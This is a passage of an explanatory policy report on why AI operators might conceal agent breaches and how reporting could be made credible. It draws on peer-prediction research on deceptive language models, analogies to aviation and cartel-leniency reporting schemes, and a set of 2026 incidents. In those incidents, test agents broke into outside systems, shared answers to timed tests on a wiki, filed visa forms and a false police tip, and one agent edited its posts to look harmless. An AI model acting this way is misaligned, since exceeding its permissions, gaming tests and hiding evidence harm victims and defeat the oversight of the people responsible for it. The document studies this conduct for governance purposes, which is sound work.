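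Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question and are scored without using the correct answer. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so it does well if its answer helps the expert predict what the others wrote.

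The researchers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in the training experiment and told one to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

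Peer scoring also distinguished honest models from deceptive ones well when the expert was much weaker than they were. Direct grading did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, while peer scoring still worked when they were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the other participants, so a misleading answer harms the expert's predictions more and gets a lower score.

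Other results were less consistent. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Breach reports may be more like the humanities and general knowledge than mathematics, because operators can't work out from general principles what happened on a server.

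In experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored better than honesty once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored better on the whole, even when most of the other participants were lying. Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future research.

Their theory covers participants with different initial beliefs, but it needs many of them. Suppose there are two possible answers and the two limits on how far beliefs can vary add up to 1. To guarantee with 95% probability that no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying, their formula requires about 626 participants and as many experts. Fewer might be enough in practice, but two operators are far fewer than that.

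These results are encouraging for AI training, but they provide little evidence about whether peer scores would outweigh an operator's reasons to hide a breach. The models didn't risk losing customers, and when the researchers trained them on peer scores, no competing reward favored lying.

### Victims and whistleblowers

Even without scoring, B's report can expose a breach that A concealed, provided the traces in B's logs are clear enough to justify an audit of A. With no reporting charge, A reports once the detection probability reaches 1/7. If that probability starts at 0.1, a 5% chance that someone else independently exposes the breach is enough to raise it to 1/7. If B finds traces 60% of the time, it would need to report only one in twelve of the cases where it finds them.

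This approach needs no bets, no estimates of what operators believe and no payments to honest ones. Peer scoring therefore seems worthwhile only when traces are strong enough to shift the odds but too weak to support an audit. Victims do sometimes notice intrusions, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an intruding agent in 2026. But B may keep quiet if its report would show its customers that the attacker reached B too, or if it depends on A's software. B may also exaggerate if it competes with A.

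Employees of A can report breaches that left no trace outside the company. They can also say whether staff opened the alert, which B's logs can't show and which would help an authority tell concealment from ignorance. If ten employees know about a breach, each needs only about a 0.5% chance of speaking up to give the required 5% chance that someone does. Employees also make collusion between A and B riskier, because anyone at either company who knows about it could reveal it.

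The authority could discourage false accusations by paying whistleblowers only after an audit confirms their claims. It would also have to protect them from A, which has much more power over its staff than over B. A could respond by letting fewer employees see security alerts or by investigating less, which would bring back the problem of operators that choose not to look.

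## Do promises to reporters hold? Evidence from aviation, cartels and AI

In the earlier example with no reporting charge, a broken promise would have cost operator A 3 on top of its disclosure cost of 2, and A reported its breach as long as it put the chance of that at 50% or less. We can calculate from theory how much trust an operator needs, but not how much real authorities earn. Two older schemes provide decades of evidence on that. US pilots report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and companies that have fixed prices confess to competition authorities. Both schemes offer a safe harbour, a promise to spare those who report in good faith some or all of the penalties.

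### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so a pilot who has broken a rule by mistake has good reason not to tell the agency. When the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975, it collected the reports itself, but the following year it handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. It attributes the success of ASRS partly to this separation of reporting from enforcement and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the aviation industry early in the design.

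A pilot who reports an incident to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) puts their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing and keep no copy, according to TinyFish (2026), an AI company that compared ASRS with a proposed scheme for AI agents. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot filed within ten days.

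The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or repeat offenders, whom the FAA's guidance defines as pilots with another violation in the past five years. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA can put the violation on the pilot's record. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina recalls filing a report after clipping the corner of controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and Accascina mistook an order to stay out for permission to enter. The mistake did no harm, but the same confusion could cause a collision in other circumstances.

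A pilot has little to lose by filing a report. The report doesn't tell the FAA who made the mistake, so it doesn't raise the chance of getting caught, and it removes the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. A pilot who faces a 60-day suspension and puts the chance of discovery at one in four avoids an average of 15 days' suspension by filing. Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, a pilot who reported would instead be suspended for those 15 days. The FAA gives up the deterrence that suspension would provide, which probably matters little when mistakes are honest. It would matter more for AI operators, because an operator that expects no penalty has less reason to spend money on preventing breaches.

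Returning the strip also solves most of the commitment problem. NASA can't hand over a name it no longer has, so pilots don't have to trust a regulator not to use it. An AI scheme could copy this step, but it would protect operators less. There are hundreds of thousands of US pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most advanced models, so the account of an incident might be enough to identify the company. Discarding names would also limit the warnings an authority could give. It could still tell B about the method used to attack A, but not that the data B shares with A might be corrupted.

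### What two million reports can and cannot show

ASRS has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim. Pilots would be unlikely to keep filing so many if reports regularly led to punishment, so the total is good evidence that they trust the promise. TinyFish says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

The total number of reports is much weaker evidence of truthfulness, because nobody knows how many mistakes pilots make. Suppose they make 1,000, controllers notice 250 of them, and pilots file only when they suspect that a controller noticed. NASA gets about 250 accurate reports and never hears of the other 750. If the number of reports doubled, pilots might be making twice as many mistakes or might just be more candid. Pilots also have a reason to describe a deliberate shortcut as a slip, since the waiver covers only inadvertent violations. NASA can't check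 with the pilot once it has returned the identification strip.

Pilots' mistakes are also fairly visible. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what is happening without a report, and that an AI oversight body relying on volunteered evidence has no similar leverage. The waiver is valuable to pilots only because they might get caught anyway.

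A neutral recipient isn't enough to make a scheme work. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for close calls, and NASA again received the reports, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes. ASRS takes reports from individual pilots, whose interests differ from their airline's, so its closest AI equivalent might be a channel for engineers rather than their employers.

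### How leniency turns cartel members against each other

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Any member can expose the others, and leniency programmes exploit this by sparing the first one to confess. The US Justice Department has had such a programme since 1978. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, giving up much of its discretion to refuse.

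Suppose two companies have just ended a cartel. Each faces a fine of 12 if the authority finds out, and the chance of that is 0.1 if both stay silent. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first.

| A company's expected loss | If the other stays silent | If the other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 0 | 6 |
| Stay silent | 1.2 | 12 |

Each company does better by confessing, whatever the other does. A cartel that is still making money is harder to break, because a member that confesses gives up its share of future profits. But a member that plans to undercut the others can now confess at the same time, so members have less reason to trust one another.

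Researchers normally see only the cartels that authorities discover, which makes the effect of leniency hard to measure. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore studied the timing of US discoveries over 20 years. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump as soon as the programme begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both patterns after 1993. Fitting a model to the data, he estimated that leniency lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%.

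Suppose there are 1,000 industries and, using invented starting rates, 10% of those without a cartel form one each period, while the authorities break up 20% of existing cartels. The numbers settle at about 333 cartels and 67 discoveries per period. With Miller's two changes, discoveries jump to 108 and then decline to about 36, while the number of cartels falls to about 112. An official who looked only at the final number of confessions and discoveries would conclude that the programme had failed. However, Miller's estimates depend on the model, and there was no comparison group because the programme applied to the whole country at once.

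Laboratory experiments also let researchers observe cartels that go undetected. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had anonymous pairs of participants set prices over many rounds and let them discuss prices if both wished. Each participant earned 100 points per round if both charged the competitive price, and 180 if both charged the price that maximized their combined earnings. A participant could earn 296 by undercutting a partner who charged that higher price. Pairs that discussed prices had a 10% chance of being detected and fined 200 points each, and either member could report the cartel.

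Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Participants reported partners who had cheated them, even though they had to pay the fine too, and this made cheating less attractive. Leniency reduced the number of cartels further but made the surviving ones more stable. Participants reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when reporting earned a reward. Waiving fines may also not be enough for an authority that wants warnings from operators.

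### When customers sue after a confession

A competition authority's promise doesn't stop overcharged customers from suing. Suppose exposure costs each company in the example a further 4 in damages. If the other company stays silent, confessing costs a company 4, while staying silent costs it 0.1 × (12 + 4) = 1.6 on average. A company then does better by confessing only if it thinks the other is at least 29% likely to confess.

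Legislators have had to limit the risk that customers' damages claims pose to companies that report a cartel, because competition authorities couldn't. Under US law, a cartel member can owe three times the harm that the whole cartel caused. If two companies each overcharged their customers by 2, the total harm is 4 and either company could owe 12. Under a 2004 law, a company with leniency owes only the actual harm from its own sales, here 2, if it helps the customers with their case. The EU's 2014 directive on damages claims bars courts from ordering the disclosure of leniency statements.

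Courts can also hold an authority to its promise. The Justice Department gave the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen conditional leniency in 2003, but revoked it the next year, alleging that the company had carried on with the cartel after claiming to have stopped. Prosecutors then indicted the company, but a federal court dismissed the indictment in 2007, finding that Stolt-Nielsen had kept its side of the agreement. Other companies considering a confession would have noticed that enforcing the promise took more than three years of litigation.

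An operator's disclosure cost works much like these damages claims. Suppose an attack has spread from A to B, each knows about the other's breach, and d = 2, s = 12 and p = 0.1. If everyone who reports escapes the penalty, A prefers to report once it thinks there is about a 5% chance that B will report. If only the first to report escapes, this threshold rises to 9%, because A might report second. The authority should therefore usually spare both operators if both report, unless it badly needs the faster reports that a race would bring. Neither rule creates this pressure when only A knows about its breach.

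### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organizations, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors to the draft included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names ASRS as an example of what the alliance has in mind.

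Members could include AI developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited another organization's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorization. The duty would extend to some near misses and would apply even if the operator had believed the agent was in a simulation. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, tool calls, permissions and credentials.

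Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | File a confidential report with SAFE |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

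The draft is much less specific about protecting those who report. It promises confidentiality and neutral governance and lists removing identifying details as a principle, but it includes no formal safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The logs a member preserves for SAFE could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit against that member. Accascina objects that SAFE also has no counterpart to NASA, because participating organizations would run it and governments could only observe. He would prefer individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to become public by default.

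SAFE can't fine anyone, so its heaviest credible penalty is probably expulsion. A would have to publish its own account within 30 days, so it would bear the full disclosure cost of 2. At p = 0.25, A would report only if being expelled after a concealed breach cost it at least 6. If its report stayed confidential and had less than a 25% chance of leaking, A would report even without the threat of a penalty. The publication deadline therefore removes much of the incentive that confidentiality creates. The draft allows exceptions for security, legal and investigative reasons, which would soften this effect but also give a reluctant operator an excuse for delay.

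An early warning to B is still the most valuable part of the plan, and it comes first in the timetable. But B could also learn from the warning that it has grounds to sue A. A safe harbour that covered only regulators would not remove the risk of that lawsuit.

The Open Secure AI Alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats to carry over to AI. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to join. But a company's support for a draft is weak evidence that it would report a damaging breach. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, were not members in August. In September, the alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

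### What the largest developers want

OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members are Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for the safety and security purposes listed in the agreement. Companies can impose such limits on each other by contract, but not on a regulator.

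The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing among companies from formal reports to an authority. It warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or an advantage to competitors. It also recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme not trigger a legal duty to report, arguing that companies would otherwise rationally limit what they share.

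This agrees with the theory, but the Forum's members have an obvious interest in the conclusion because they are the companies that would face the penalties. The brief also doesn't discuss the risk that, under the proposed separation, six competitors could know about a serious incident while the authority and the companies exposed to it did not. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses and less severe incidents, and formal reports for incidents above a defined threshold. That limits the problem only if the threshold is low enough to include the incidents other operators need to know about. The brief describes the first year's results as promising and credits the shared information with specific security improvements, but it gives no figures on how much members shared or withheld.

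Wei and Heim reach a similar view from the nine industries. They find that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. They propose separate systems, in which non-regulators receive the voluntary reports and regulators enforce the mandatory ones. They exclude security incidents from their main analysis, so their conclusions apply less directly when an attacker has taken over an operator's agent than when the agent caused harm by itself.

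### One agency's request and another's subpoena

The US government began asking companies for reports before it had decided what would happen to those that reported. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and searched for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

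Anthropic also informed the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. The task force replied with a public statement that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents, repair the harm and "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full text. The statement offers no leniency for prompt disclosure and names no penalty for concealment, so an operator can learn little from it about the consequences of disclosing or concealing an incident.

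On 14 October, five days after that statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long and demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which dates the start of the investigation to the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, had reported on the investigation in September, so Anthropic's October disclosure can't have started it.

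The task force's statement made no promises, so the subpoenas didn't break any. But the FTC used its own legal powers to demand documents about the same kind of incident that the task force wanted companies to report voluntarily. A promise of leniency from the task force would not, by itself, have taken those powers away. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the task force's leaders, which could make coordination easier, but an understanding between officials wouldn't bind their successors or the states. On the same day as the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a different matter, the safety of its chatbot for users, including children.

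Suppose that any exposure of A's breach, through its own report or through an audit, leads other agencies to impose a further loss of x. With no reporting charge and the usual figures, A reports only if

2 + x ≤ 0.25 × (14 + x),

which means that x can be at most 2. Legal fees and staff time count towards this total, so an investigation that ended without a fine could still be enough to discourage the next report.

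The task force has since put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system for AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a White House account that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's site, the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits would be a step towards a safe harbour, but agencies can ignore the recommendation, and customers could still sue.

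### What would make a promise to operators credible

The most reliable promises in these cases are the ones the authority can't easily break. NASA returns the part of the report form that identifies the reporter, and the 1993 cartel leniency policy removed much of the prosecutors' discretion. For operators of AI agents, an independent body without the power to fine could receive the reports, and a statute could bar regulators and courts from using them against the operator that filed them. The operator would also need written criteria for who qualifies, so that it could predict whether it would be protected before filing and enforce the promise in court afterwards.

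Protection from lawsuits may matter as much as protection from fines. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from disclosure in litigation. The survey covers only what individuals say they would do, but companies seem to share the worry. Wei and Heim also cite research showing that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A safe harbour could discourage this by covering only operators that preserve complete logs.

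The strongest argument against a broad safe harbour is that it would shift losses onto victims. If A's carelessness let an attacker into B's systems, B should arguably be able to recover its losses even though A reported promptly. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would agree to grant AI companies immunity after the recent incidents. A narrower law could protect the report but let B sue on other evidence, or it could waive fines but not compensation. Either version would bring in fewer reports than full immunity, because A would still expect to pay something. ASRS and cartel leniency both have exclusions, so a promise can be useful without covering everything.

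Exclusions should be clear, because companies exploit vague ones. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. An AI safe harbour that excluded "reckless" operators without defining the word could instead leave careful operators unsure whether it protected them.

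No existing evidence shows how AI operators would respond to a credible promise. GovAI, a research organization, judges in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, but experience under those rules can't show what a strong safe harbour would do. Comparing the number of reports before and after a safe harbour was introduced wouldn't show its effect either, because the number of agents is growing and operators may be getting better at detecting breaches.

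A better measure would be the share of breaches discovered by outsiders that operators had already reported. If victims and researchers found 40 breaches and operators had already reported 30 of them, the reporting rate for those breaches would be 75%. The rate for all breaches would probably be lower, since operators have the most reason to report the ones that outsiders are likely to find. Random audits would give a fairer sample. If one state or industry introduced a safe harbour and its reporting rate rose while rates elsewhere stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the promise worked. Researchers would also need to track what happened to operators that reported, including any lawsuits or investigations that used their reports, because later operators will judge the promise by those cases.

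## Would a concealed breach be found and punished? Evidence from the agent incidents of 2026

An operator that trusts the authority completely may still stay silent if it doubts that anyone would find its breach. With no reporting charge, it reports only if the detection probability p is at least d/(s + d), where d is the disclosure cost and s the concealment penalty. A run of incidents in 2026 gives a rough idea of how large p and s are. In these incidents, agents that companies or researchers were testing or training got into other people's systems without being told to. Unlike in the breach at A, no attacker had taken over the agents.

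### Who found the incidents

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. It announced the breach on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and told the police, but it didn't know which AI model had powered the attack.

OpenAI came forward five days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that OpenAI connected its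 agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

OpenAI was much slower to acknowledge that other agents had been using DseWiki, a mostly disused German programming wiki, to share answers to timed tests. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by outside researchers at collusion.wiki, reports about 18,000 posts, starting on 24 May. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first looked at the wiki on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI found out and stepped in. OpenAI said nothing publicly until the researchers and Reuters exposed the episode on 4 September, 75 days after that first visit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

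Nobody outside OpenAI noticed the Australian breach before the company reported it. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes that date from government documents, although the prime minister had earlier said 18 July. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a government agency's inbox for public reports of security flaws, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. An inquiry will examine why Australia's security agencies missed the breach and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

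Anthropic also found its incidents by going back through old records. After OpenAI's July announcement, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations, none of which had noticed. The law firm Lowenstein compares this case with OpenAI's and dates the earliest intrusion to April. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted the 20 visa applications in May and August, and that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect the tip until late September, and Hoefer reports that the police criticized the delay.

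The quickest discovery was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. An agent it was testing proposed malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to support the proposal. AISI's monitoring flagged suspicious traffic within four days, and the institute published a report a week later. A student, Sinan Can Demir, had independently spotted the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer, according to SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

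| Incident | Who identified it first | First public account | Time since it began | Duty to report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | About a week | Disputed in the EU; officials say none in California |
| Posts on the German wiki | OpenAI, apparently | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 15 weeks | Possible in the EU |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 14 weeks | No clear US duty |
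| Three intrusions by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | At least three months | No clear US duty |
| Malicious code in AISI's test | AISI and a student | AISI, 4 August | 10 days | US state laws cover developers, not AISI |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | Anthropic, October | Over four months | No clear US duty |

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

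### What the list suggests about detection

Agents broke into five organizations in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in the table, and only Hugging Face noticed. Taken at face value, that gives a detection probability of 0.2, which would be enough to make A report in the running example, where d = 2, s = 12 and the minimum probability is 1/7 (about 0.14).

But 0.2 is probably too high. An intrusion that neither the victim nor the operator disclosed can't appear in the table, and adding such cases would lower the share that victims exposed. Five cases is a tiny sample. Hugging Face is also a technology company that uses AI to search its security records for signs of attack, and a small business would be less likely to notice an intrusion. The table lists no incidents at several other large developers, which may have had none, may not have looked, or may not have told anyone.

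Outsiders exposed the Hugging Face intrusion and the wiki posts, and OpenAI had announced neither. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July and disclosed it a day later, so a larger penalty for concealment would have changed nothing. But it seems to have known about the wiki posts for more than two months without announcing them. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but won't say when, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before the public found out.

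The Medicare breach and the three intrusions by Anthropic's models came to light because the companies searched their old records. Anthropic did so only after OpenAI's announcement showed there might be something to find, which fits the theory that operators look harder when they expect others to discover a breach. One disclosure can therefore lead to several more. Neither search would have worked if the records had been deleted. An operator that kept its logs for only 30 days couldn't have found in late July what its agents did in April.

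### Testing and ordinary use

These cases don't show how often agents cause incidents in ordinary commercial use. Lowenstein notes that the July and August disclosures all came from evaluations with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access and switched off filters that block hacking. The agent behind the Medicare breach was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, and Anthropic was testing the model that filed the visa forms.

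Agents sold to customers have more safeguards, so they may misbehave less often, but their incidents are probably harder to find. A laboratory running a test usually keeps a detailed record of what the model did and employs people who can interpret it. A company that uses an agent to answer customers' emails may have neither. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't observe incidents on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that deploy agents.

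The probability of detecting a breach like A's could also be well below the rate in these cases. When an agent breaks into someone else's system, the victim has a chance to notice, but if an attacker copies records from A's system, there may be no outside victim with its own logs.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

An outsider who notices an intrusion still has to find out who was responsible. Let v be the chance that an outsider notices an incident and t the chance that the outsider can then trace it to the operator. The outsider's contribution to p is v × t. If v = 0.3 and t = 0.4, this contribution is 0.12, which is less than the 1/7 (about 0.14) that A needs even with the large penalty. Doubling t to 0.8 would raise it to 0.24.

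Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't identify the model. The wiki researchers had an easier task because about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. After they published their findings, volunteers searched for similar phrases and odd account names elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. The volunteers hadn't traced the activity on most of these sites to any company. Much of it remains unconfirmed, and some may have nothing to do with OpenAI. An operator whose agents used ordinary names would probably have been much harder to discover.

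Agents can also make the evidence misleading. Lowenstein describes how the agent in AISI's test edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless and considered adopting a new identity after a human reviewer challenged its code. Several agents reused credentials that earlier agents had left behind. An outsider relying on the public record could have blamed the wrong account or missed the incident. Records that the agent can't change are therefore important for attribution as well as audits.

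Outside investigators may not solve the problem either. OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to about a week of activity and gave the investigators a few days at its offices. The reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August didn't explicitly mention the wiki, although visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at it in June. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that such investigators depend on the company's goodwill for future access. An authority that relies on audits to find concealed incidents should therefore choose what its auditors examine.

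### Which incidents companies have to report

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI systems. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other laws cover some of the same events. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. But OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken personal information from the Medicare portal, and a model that submits a false visa form hasn't exposed anyone's data.

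Three states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines this definition in detail. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

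According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet this threshold. Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests why. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it wasn't clear from the public evidence whether they had tried to deceive OpenAI or had just used every means available to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest requirement to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the intrusion fell far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses the laws cover.

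Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to learn whether an incident meets these conditions, when a report is supposed to start that investigation. The definition also makes concealment easier to defend, because an operator that keeps quiet can argue in good faith that the law didn't apply, and an authority that finds out later may be unable to prove that it did.

The deadlines are strict by comparison:

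| Law | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; Nolan gives limits of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents | In force, with an investigation of OpenAI under way |

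If a 15-day limit had covered the Medicare breach and started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly recorded it, the email to the agency would have been two weeks late. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents sooner. The false police tip went undetected for about two months, and a 72-hour limit from discovery wouldn't have shortened that delay.

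Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It still isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the intrusion. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

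Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. It probably has little bearing on the 2026 cases, which involved general-purpose models, and the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems.

### The federal process begun in October

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued more detailed guidance within days of the White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure. Hoefer explains that this guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The visa forms seem to fit that definition, even though the State Department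 said that nobody had compromised its systems.

The voluntary guidance recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and look for the root cause. It also sets up channels for them to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

But A's breach wouldn't count as a control incident. If an attacker directs an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email, the guidance treats the attack as the main cause and classifies the event as a cybersecurity incident. The task force's own process is supposed to cover breaches and hacks as well. An operator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so it would help if operators reported both kinds of incident to the same place.

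### Putting the penalties into the reporting condition

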